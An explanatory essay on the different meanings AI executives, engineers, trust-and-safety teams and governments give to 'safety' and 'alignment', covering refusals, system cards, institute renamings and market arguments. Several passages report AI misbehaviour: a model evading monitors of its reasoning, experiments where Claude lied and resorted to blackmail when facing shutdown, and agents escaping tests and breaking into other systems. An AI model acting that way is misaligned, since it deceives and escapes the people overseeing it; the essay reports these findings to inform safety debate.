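# What AI executives mean by "safety" and "alignment"

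## Where the words "safety" and "alignment" come from

Leaders of artificial intelligence companies describe much of their work as "safety" or "alignment", but they use each word to mean different things at different times. On September 16, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) what the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, would and would not discuss with users under 18. He wrote: "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens." In a post on X on November 30, 2026, which NDTV Profit reprinted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called for limits on how smart superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. He added that "these limits can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases".

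Altman used "safety" in 2025 to mean keeping a distressed fifteen-year-old away from certain conversations, and in 2026 to mean keeping people in charge of machines smarter than they are. Both uses existed before him, because engineers, internet companies and AI researchers each already had their own meaning for the word. AI executives have inherited all of these meanings.

### Safety in engineering

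Engineers settled on a definition of safety years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards for products and systems, the worldwide standards federations ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO and IEC treat "acceptable" as a synonym for "tolerable".

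Under this definition, a product's safety depends on the context in which it is used, and some risk always remains. A saw may be acceptable in a workshop, where the employer can train people and make them wear goggles, but unacceptable in a home. Context also includes what ISO and IEC call "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier didn't intend but that results from predictable human behaviour, including that of children. Designers therefore have to work out who will use the product, how those people will use and misuse it, and what hazards arise between installation and disposal. They then estimate the risk to each group and reduce it, repeating the process until the risk is tolerable.

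Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the same conception underlies industrial standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. Safety engineers count severe psychological injury as harm to health, along with physical injury, and they study problems such as overcrowded cockpit displays that slow pilots' reactions. But they set a high threshold for what counts as harm.

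ISO and IEC also advise writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can and name the objective instead, because the public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards". They recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example, and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of a safe one. AI companies have mostly not taken this advice. If Altman had followed it, he would have written in 2025 about keeping minors away from sexual and self-harm material, and in 2026 about the ability to monitor and correct very capable systems, and the two meanings would have been easy to tell apart. "AI safety" is also a compound, and according to the entry *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning shifts a little in some compounds, such as "product safety", and changes completely in others, such as "safety belt".

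### Trust and safety

The word "safety" has a different origin at internet companies. In a 1999 press release, the auction site eBay introduced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which gave users easy access to customer support and to escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues) explains that "trust" meant trust among eBay's users and between them and the company, while "safety" meant keeping those users safe. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, whose job was to spot fraud before money changed hands.

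The job grew with the web. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's (TSPA) *Introduction to Trust & Safety* describes teams that started with fraud, spam and malware. After social media filled with users' posts, these teams came to write their companies' content rules and build the tools that enforce them. Cryst and colleagues list child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate speech, harassment and disinformation among the field's concerns. In many of these cases the product has not malfunctioned. Someone who threatens a family through a messaging app is using it as designed, to send a message, and the harm lies in what the message says. The closest category in the engineers' scheme is foreseeable misuse.

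Trust and safety had commercial motives from early on, and the profession acknowledges them. TSPA says the field grew partly because companies realised that unchecked abuse would erode their reputations and profits. In *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, Guarna (2026) traces the function's rise at eBay between 1995 and 2007 to corporate pressures as the start-up became a public company. The legal scholars Citron and Waldman, one of whom advised many technology companies, write that for decades American firms pointed to their content moderation and safety features to resist laws that would have made them accountable for abuse by their users.

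The work is still genuine. Taking down images of child abuse protects children, regardless of its effect on the share price. But anyone who comes to AI from the internet industry brings a meaning of "safety" in which one department is responsible for protecting users, setting content rules and protecting the company's reputation.

### The research field, and "alignment"

The research field called AI safety grew up around two other worries, accidents and superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) examines how learning systems can cause accidental harm, for instance because their designers specified the wrong goal or because conditions in the world differ from those in training. (Dario Amodei, then at Google, now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.) On superintelligence, Fearnley and Habli quote Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked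 at OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind, on the fear that humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful" species and lose the ability to shape its future.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) covers both worries by defining a safe AI system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, their surroundings and institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. Under this definition, a criminal's use of a model to break into a hospital's computers need not be a safety failure, because the criminal intends the harm. The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which Fearnley and Habli cite, instead put misuse under safety, alongside societal harms and loss of control.

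Researchers also disagree about what their field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest account, that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find this at odds with how people in the field often talk. Some researchers describe the goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a largely technical branch of safety engineering, which excludes projects that the simplest account would include.

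"Alignment" first referred to the narrower problem of giving a powerful machine the goals its makers intend. In 1960, before the problem had that name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. A machine pursues the goal it is given, including any mistake in it, and the mistake matters more as the machine becomes more capable. Researchers worried about superintelligence began calling this problem "alignment" in the 2010s, and the word has since acquired looser meanings.

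In its most careful writing, OpenAI still distinguishes between safety, alignment and human control. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* requires that powerful systems remain "safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", which suggests that the three are different. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which accompanied Altman's post on superintelligence. According to NDTV Profit, they argue there that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control.

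### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli give the fullest account of how "safety" came to cover so much. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how words for harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. The word later expanded to milder acts, including ones that were neither deliberate nor repeated, a change Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

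Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' definition as their baseline and find that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded both horizontally and vertically. Horizontally, it has come to include injustice, as when a hiring system disadvantages applicants because of their race. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, counted systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. On their account, human extinction is another horizontal addition. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped from trauma and severe injury to lowered wellbeing, anxiety and dependence on a chatbot. Some researchers now want safety tests to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content, partly to protect users' mental wellbeing.

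Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened mostly because of the technology. Older systems followed fixed rules within well-marked boundaries, which limited the kinds of harm they could do. They could not, for example, persuade people to depend on them. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the wider meaning is a good thing, though others have strong views on this.

The account compares a selection of statements from governments, institutes and researchers with a baseline from engineering. This is enough to establish that the wide uses exist, but not how common each one is or when it overtook the narrow use.

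How the meaning of "safety" appears to have changed also depends on which earlier meaning is used for comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from getting banks' AI to make fair loans. In his view, the word already covered extinction, and fair lending was added later. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, instead describes a narrowing over the past decade, as congressional hearings, newspaper columns and technology entrepreneurs have increasingly presented AI safety as mainly about extinction.

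These accounts can all be true if several groups were using the word "safety" at once, and the separate histories of engineering, eBay and the research field suggest that they were. If so, saying that several vocabularies merged describes what happened at least as well as saying that a single concept was stretched. An executive who uses "safety" broadly may just have picked up a word that was already broad, so broad use alone is poor evidence of an intention to mislead.

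"Safety" is also increasingly used to cover ordinary product faults. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) describes a growing focus on practical failures that do direct harm, ahead of existential risk. It cites UL 3115, a document from the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories that applies one framework for evaluating safety to self-driving cars, medical devices and purely digital products such as customer service applications. ISO and IEC, by contrast, insist on distinguishing quality from safety, though they allow that a product may need quality to be consistently safe.

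### Models, training, refusals and guardrails

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Because that limit changes quickly, a model that was at the frontier when its makers described its risks may be unremarkable a year later.

Training on human feedback shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. People compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the company adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The result depends on what the company asks people to reward, such as courtesy, accuracy or declining to help with a crime, so the same technique can count as product improvement, safety or alignment.

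A refusal is when a model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it to. Altman described an example in his post on teenagers, though he did not use the word. He said OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, even in creative writing, but that it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

A guardrail is any restriction that a company builds into or around a product to block unwanted outputs or actions. Some guardrails are refusals trained into the model. Others sit outside it, such as the system Altman described that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applies the under-18 rules when in doubt. The engineers rank guards below changes to the design itself, because experience shows that even good guards fail or people get round them.

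### Five senses of "safety"

Four questions separate the meanings that executives give to the word: who is harmed, how badly, what counts as failure, and which team does the work. The categories overlap. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is a limit on content, as is a refusal to write a crude joke, but the first is meant to prevent killing, and the severity of the harm distinguishes the two. The question about teams gives the least certain answers because companies divide the work differently, and the last column describes only a typical arrangement. It is still worth asking because a promise to hire more safety staff means little until one knows which team will get them.

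| Sense of "safety" | Who is harmed? | How badly? | What counts as failure? | Which team does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | People who see the material, and the groups it targets | From offence to serious harm | The model says or shows something that the company's rules forbid | Trust and safety, with the staff who write content policy and train refusals |
| User protection | The person using the product, above all minors and people in distress | From lowered wellbeing to death | Use of the product feeds distress, dependence or self-harm | Trust and safety, with specialists in mental health and child protection |
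| Product reliability | Customers, and the company itself | Usually lost money or reputation; worse in medicine or driving | The model makes errors or behaves inconsistently | Product engineering and quality testing |
| Prevention of misuse | Third parties, possibly very many | From a single fraud to mass casualties | Someone gets real help with a cyberattack, a weapon or another crime | Security and threat intelligence, with the staff who test for dangerous capabilities |
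| Prevention of loss of control | Potentially everyone | Up to human extinction | A system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it | Researchers in alignment, monitoring and control |

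## Safety as limits on what a chatbot says

When an AI company says its new model is safer than the last one, the supporting figures often measure how well the model follows the company's rules about what it may say. The company first writes these rules down, then turns them into model behaviour in several stages.

### From written rules to refusal rates

OpenAI states its general principles in a document called the Model Spec. It also has policies on particular subjects, such as self-harm and sexual content, with stricter limits for users under 18. The company trains its models to follow both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable widely released model, this training involves working through many examples of how the principles apply to real situations. Later in training, the company rewards answers that comply.

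For some years this training taught models to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a July 4th party, doing a school project or building explosives, and the request doesn't show which. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to focus on the content of their answers, and to help as much as they can without including anything dangerous. A model trained this way can refuse less often than its predecessor and still follow the rules better.

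Companies also use filters, which are typically separate models that read requests or answers and label the ones that break a rule. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two such models that anyone can download. They take a written policy and a piece of text and reason about whether the text falls under the policy, so a company can change what they flag by editing the policy.

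To measure the result, OpenAI gathers difficult conversations that resemble hard cases from real use and calculates a "safe completion rate", which is how often the model's responses and actions stay within its policies. "Safe" here means "allowed by OpenAI's policies". If the company relaxed its rules on erotic fiction, some replies that used to count as unsafe would count as safe, with no change to the model. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because policies and grading methods change, and notes that error rates on deliberately hard prompts are not typical of ordinary use. It also counts refusals of harmless requests as a fault.

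Researchers outside the companies use "safety" in much the same way. The entry for Stanford AIMS's public benchmark *SimpleSafetyTests* describes 100 blunt requests on topics such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and a classifier that marks each reply safe or unsafe.

### What a system card includes under "safety"

The Astra card opens with seven points about "the safety of this launch". The first is that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, a level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls Critical. The seventh includes more consistent limits for teenagers. The chapters that follow cover all five senses of "safety".

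| Part of the card | What OpenAI measures | Sense of "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | How often responses and actions stay within policy, with separate tests for under-18s | Content safety and user protection |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the rules) | How often the model withholds help with biological, violent or cyber harm | Content safety and prevention of misuse |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files) | How often an attacker can redirect the model | Prevention of misuse and product reliability |
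| Health | Quality of medical answers, and conduct in long simulated conversations about mental health | Product reliability and user protection |
| Hallucinations | Factual errors in the kind of conversation where users had reported them | Product reliability |
| Alignment | Whether the model gets round restrictions, exceeds its authority or deceives users | Prevention of loss of control, and product reliability |

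Other OpenAI documents mix the senses of "safety" more freely. The contents page of *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists disallowed content, jailbreaks and hallucinations under "observed safety challenges". Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes the company's "safety evaluations hub", which also covers both hallucination rates and harmful content.

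There is a decent argument for using "safety" as such a broad category. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) argues that what counts as safe depends on where people use a model. In healthcare, safety may mean accurate diagnosis and patient privacy, while in education it may mean material suited to a child's age. Companies also have practical reasons to report these measures, since the tests are repeatable and produce a numerical score before a model's release.

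The argument supports reporting many measures but not combining them into the claim that a model is "safer", because the measures can move in different directions. OpenAI reports that Astra keeps to its content rules better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and does better on alignment tests, but is harder to monitor. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI states this in the card's opening summary, but a reader told only that Astra is "safer" would not know it.

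### The claim that a new model refuses more

OpenAI has advertised refusals as progress since at least March 2023, when it launched GPT-4 with the claim that the model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

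Such comparisons tend to favor the newer model. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacking models wrote the prompts for its standard jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This helps, but the older model still faces prompts chosen partly because they work on older models.

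An average can also be misleading when a single failure matters. If a model refuses 91.5 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries twenty times has about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and filters would stop some of them. OpenAI has a stricter test in which attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. The average is a reasonable measure for hate speech, but the stricter test is much closer to what the public would want to know about help with an attack on a hospital's computers.

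### The 2024 quarrel over image generators

Many people saw the pictures that Google's Gemini produced in early 2024, in which America's founding fathers were Black. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, explains how this could happen. Companies had trained their models on the internet, including its prejudices, and retraining them would have taken months. They added guardrails instead, for example to stop an image generator from showing every professional as white. If a company made such a guardrail too strong, it got absurd results.

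By then people in the industry were treating decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show as part of AI safety, as Albergotti reported in March. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, wanted people to name the particular problem: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was angrier and thought campaigners for diversity were confusing the terms on purpose because it helped them.

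Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed with the history behind these complaints. She said that academics and trust and safety teams were the first to work on safe algorithms and had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow the term to technical questions about future systems. She has a point about trust and safety teams, which handled a wide range of problems long before chatbots. But this does not resolve Aguirre's practical complaint that using one word for so many problems makes it hard to tell which one people are discussing.

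Albergotti also reported a warning from someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI. This person said that content moderation is inherently political while preventing bioweapons is not, and that putting both under "AI safety" risked making the term a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

### Altman on minors, mental health and adult freedom

Sam Altman's posts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about user protection, which OpenAI provides largely through rules on content. In September 2025 Altman described privacy, freedom, and the protection of teenagers as principles that conflict with one another. He wrote that adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they like "within very broad bounds of safety". OpenAI's phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, the model should provide flirtatious conversation if an adult wants it.

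Altman put safety first for teenagers. He said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI might also ask adults for identification in some cases or countries, which he acknowledged was "a privacy compromise". The same post briefly mentions a much larger kind of harm, a possible massive cybersecurity incident. Altman lists it, along with plans to hurt other people, among the exceptions to privacy that OpenAI may pass to human reviewers.

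Altman returned to the subject on January 20, 2026, after Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, warned people on X not to use ChatGPT and shared an article that linked it to nine deaths. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* reports the exchange and notes that OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged effects on mental health. Altman complained that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and now called it "too relaxed". He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that some of them might be in a very fragile state. He then said that Tesla's Autopilot was "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released", using "safe" in the engineering sense of whether a car might crash.

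When Altman discusses ChatGPT in these posts, he treats safety as something OpenAI can have too much of. A company can set it higher for a fifteen-year-old than for a forty-year-old, and reasonable people will disagree about how high to set it. This approach suits risks that fall mainly on the user, because adults may accept risks to themselves, but it doesn't suit a cyberattack or a released virus, because the user can't accept the risk on behalf of the victims.

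### Safety as censorship

Musk drew a different conclusion from the trouble with guardrails. By mid-2024, according to Axios, he was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as removing limits on what AI says. He also claimed that an AI that pursues the truth will be safe.

Hayden Field of The Verge interviewed former xAI employees for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026), and one called safety "a dead org" at the company. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes another from the same report, who said Musk was pushing for a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety, "in a sense", as censorship. This account of Musk's opinion comes from one anonymous former employee, and the other outlets that carried it were repeating The Verge. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX build safe vehicles without a safety team.

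A lawsuit gives some support to the claim that xAI neglected safety, but not to the claim about Musk's motive. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports engineer Devin Kim's allegation that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* notes that the company's chatbot, Grok, had also generated sexualised images of children. Preventing such images is a form of content safety that has little to do with freedom to express an opinion.

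The American vice president, JD Vance, made that distinction at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that stopping a predator from preying on a child online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He was less careful with the word "safety", saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech.

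The warning that Albergotti had reported eleven months earlier looks prescient. The first summit in the series, in 2023, had covered misuse and loss of control. Vance set its title aside, and the most memorable example of AI going wrong in his speech was a picture of George Washington. But moderation was only part of his case. He also argued that regulation would hold back growth, and that large companies that ask for safety rules may be trying to protect themselves from competitors. He could have made both arguments even if Gemini had never generated pictures of people. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited economic growth when he praised Vance for moving beyond "safety debates".

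### Two governments rename their institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on "bias or freedom of speech", which he said other programmes in his department were handling.

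Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This was only partly true. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the institute had also examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Meyer that harms from bias were well established and that the change might leave them unaddressed. Kyle's letter, eleven days after Meyer's article first appeared, suggests that the institute was still looking at AI that escapes human control, though Meyer thought it had stopped. Kyle wrote that risks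 might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them.

The American government followed on June 3, 2025, and gave a more political reason. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet CAISI's work would largely concern national security. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems, and to resist burdensome regulation abroad. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" and described a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

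Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the prevention of misuse. Kyle also kept loss of control as a concern, while Lutnick did not mention it in his statement. To some extent they separated problems that had shared a name, as Aguirre had asked. Britain's institute kept child sexual abuse, which trust and safety teams have handled for decades, because it is a crime, so the division was not between content and capabilities.

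### Whether executives changed their vocabulary too

There is less evidence that AI executives followed the governments. The clearest example is Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who moved in March 2026 to run "AI resilience" at the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. At the start of June, he called resilience "the work of our generation" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) put the foundation's planned spending on resilience at $25 billion. Altman promoted the programme on June 1, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026).

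*Sam Altman on AI Safety*, an unsigned and undated web summary, reports that Altman called AI security the defining problem of the next phase of AI. The summary is too weak a source to show when he began to use the word "security" this way, or whether he stopped using "safety".

"Resilience" means preparing society for AI, whereas refusals and filters restrict the model itself. The OpenAI Foundation compares the task to learning to live with fire, which took millennia, and argues that people have much less time to adapt to AI. The programme still uses the word "safety". A copy of Heath's interview on the Lifeboat Foundation's website lists the programme's first four areas as biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on children, and the OpenAI Foundation wants its research on children to lead to "safety standards" for AI products.

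OpenAI now uses "resilience" as well as "safety." It published a "safety overview" for Astra in September 2026, and Altman wrote of "safety measures" when he called for limits on superintelligence. The timing of the new term fits the theory that executives wanted a less politically charged word, but it fits equally well with a foundation choosing a name for a different kind of work.

### A refusal to help with a pathogen

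Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to make a virus spread more easily, and the model refuses. The refusal is content safety because OpenAI has limited the model's output, using the same written policies, training and filters that it uses for hate speech. It is also prevention of misuse because the purpose is to stop someone from killing a large number of people. A company can therefore fairly report the refusal under either heading.

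Companies back refusals of dangerous biology and chemistry requests with more safeguards than most other refusals, because a single mistake could be deadly and nobody could take the answer back. OpenAI's guidance for developers says it may block individual users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky or suspicious. A good score on hate speech doesn't show how well a model handles requests about pathogens, even when a company reports both under "safety". How far refusals reduce the risk of catastrophe is a separate question.

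The political dispute over the word "safety" mostly did not extend to this kind of refusal. Lutnick, who complained about censorship, put biosecurity and chemical weapons on CAISI's short list. Kyle named biological weapons among the first concerns of an institute that would no longer look at bias.

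## Safety as a reliable product and a good reputation

In the commercial sense, a safe model is one that a business can deploy without embarrassment, error or liability. A bank, for example, wants a model that won't insult its customers, misstate an interest rate or get the bank sued. This sense is mostly about product reliability, but it also includes resistance to misuse. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that many business customers think it is harder to push Claude, Anthropic's model, into giving instructions for a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. These harms differ enormously in size, but a company would not want its name attached to any of them.

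### Altman at TED

In an interview at the TED conference on April 11, 2025, TED's head, Chris Anderson, asked Sam Altman how OpenAI could release agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and still keep them from going too far. Anderson had just cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had told the same conference that agents were where everything could go wrong. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Altman called this the "most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced". He then said that safety and capability were becoming "one dimensional" and that "a good product is a safe product". He explained that people would not use OpenAI's agents unless they trusted them not to empty a bank account or delete data.

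Quoted alone, the sentence makes Altman look more confused than he was. Earlier in the interview, he had separated the big risks, including bioterrorism and self-improving models that escape control, from complaints about disinformation or "models saying things that they don't like". When Anderson then described an agent that copies itself across the internet, Altman referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead of repeating the point about good products. The framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and how it would reduce them before a release.

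Altman answered less well when Anderson asked why people had left OpenAI's safety team. He pointed to the company's safety record with roughly a tenth of the world's population. Anderson objected that a past record is weak evidence when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman agreed that OpenAI needed a process for dangerous models, and argued that it learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". Engineers do learn this way, but the lessons only help with catastrophes if the small failures resemble the large ones.

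### What Anthropic's customers ask for

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, made the commercial case more fully in a December 2025 interview with WIRED's Steven Levy. He asked whether the Trump administration's lack of interest in safety threatened Anthropic's "race to the top", its bet that if one company takes safety seriously, others will follow. She thought the bet was still working, largely because of customers. In the transcript of WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025), she says that no business has ever told her "we'd really like a less safe product", or asked for a car that crashes more. She asked why anyone would choose a competitor whose model hallucinates more or produces more harmful content. WIRED headlined its article *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*.

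Amodei had already used the car comparison to make a different point, after Levy brought up experiments in which Claude lied and, in one invented scenario, turned to blackmail when faced with an apparent shutdown. She said that publishing such findings was like a carmaker publishing crash-test results, which help engineers design airbags. Within a few minutes, "safety" had meant both studying a model that resists shutdown and selling one that makes fewer factual errors, and customers have far more chance to notice the errors.

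Customers sometimes want less safety, if safety includes limits on content. Altman told Anderson that OpenAI had loosened its image generator's rules on what he called "speech harms" because users wanted more freedom and the company couldn't point to real-world harm. He said he was proud of the change. Amodei's claim that customers never want less safety is much more convincing when applied to reliability, since customers don't want a model that makes things up about their accounts.

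Other Anthropic executives describe the overlap as good business. Dario Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what appeals to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's Americas operation, said customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work: "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?"

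It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success comes from safety. An executive at Salesforce, a large business software company, said that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn attributes Claude's sales largely to its performance, above all at writing software, and notes that rivals' models are considerably cheaper. IBM's commercial chief told him that a coding product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive.

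### Huang and Zuckerberg on market forces

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry depends on. He has long treated safety as a matter of making technology work properly. In an interview with Goldman Sachs, he said that "safety requires technology" and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they became more advanced. He cited training on human feedback, which makes ChatGPT's answers more relevant, accurate and appropriate, as an example of a safeguard.

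Huang gave a similar answer about catastrophe. *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports that he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" and said that new computing power was going into making AI more accurate. An accurate model may be less likely to mislead a customer, but people might still be unable to stop it.

By September 2026 AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies and broken into other firms' systems. These incidents drew attention to AI safety, and *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the main talking point on September 15, the opening day of Salesforce's annual conference. Dario Amodei, who had just published an essay calling for slower development, asked from the stage for industry-wide standards. Later in the same keynote Jensen Huang said, "We don't need any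 new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). His reason was that "the market forces are already there" (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). He said a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident in its "functionality, capability, or safety," and should pause and fix the problem if development is becoming uncontrollable.

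Huang was asking for more here than a reduction in hallucinations. Ten days later, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reported that he wanted labs to close if they could not contain their experiments. The standard is severe, but he would let each company judge whether it had met it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also appealed to the market on September 15, but he talked about "alignment". In a post on X quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he wrote that people won't use agents that "don't do what they ask", so laboratories have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". His AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that otherwise customers "will move to more aligned options", according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. As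 evidence, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its model Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that Zuckerberg and Wang wanted independent evaluators in addition to relying on customers. It also reports that Wang described racing towards self-improving AI as one of the riskiest paths to loss of control.

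### Does the market reward safety?

The market can protect the public from catastrophe only if customers can observe an AI system's failures and are willing to pay to avoid them, and if the work that prevents those failures also prevents catastrophes. Altman's example of an agent that empties a customer's bank account fits these conditions well, but they fit badly when a model very occasionally gives someone real help towards a weapon and the victims are not customers. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

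Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of emptying a given customer's account. With a million customers, it would empty about a thousand accounts a year. The victims would notice, complain to the company and probably talk to journalists, so the company would soon know it had a problem.

Suppose the other model gives useful help with a weapon in one in ten billion conversations. The person who receives the help has no reason to report it, because the product did what he wanted. Everybody else gets the same service they would have had without the flaw, and may learn of it only after an attack. Testers can look for the flaw beforehand, but customers have to trust whoever reports the results. Sellers' claims aren't always reliable, even about common faults. Huang told CNBC that generative AI was "no longer hallucinating", which The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims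 AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls factually incorrect.

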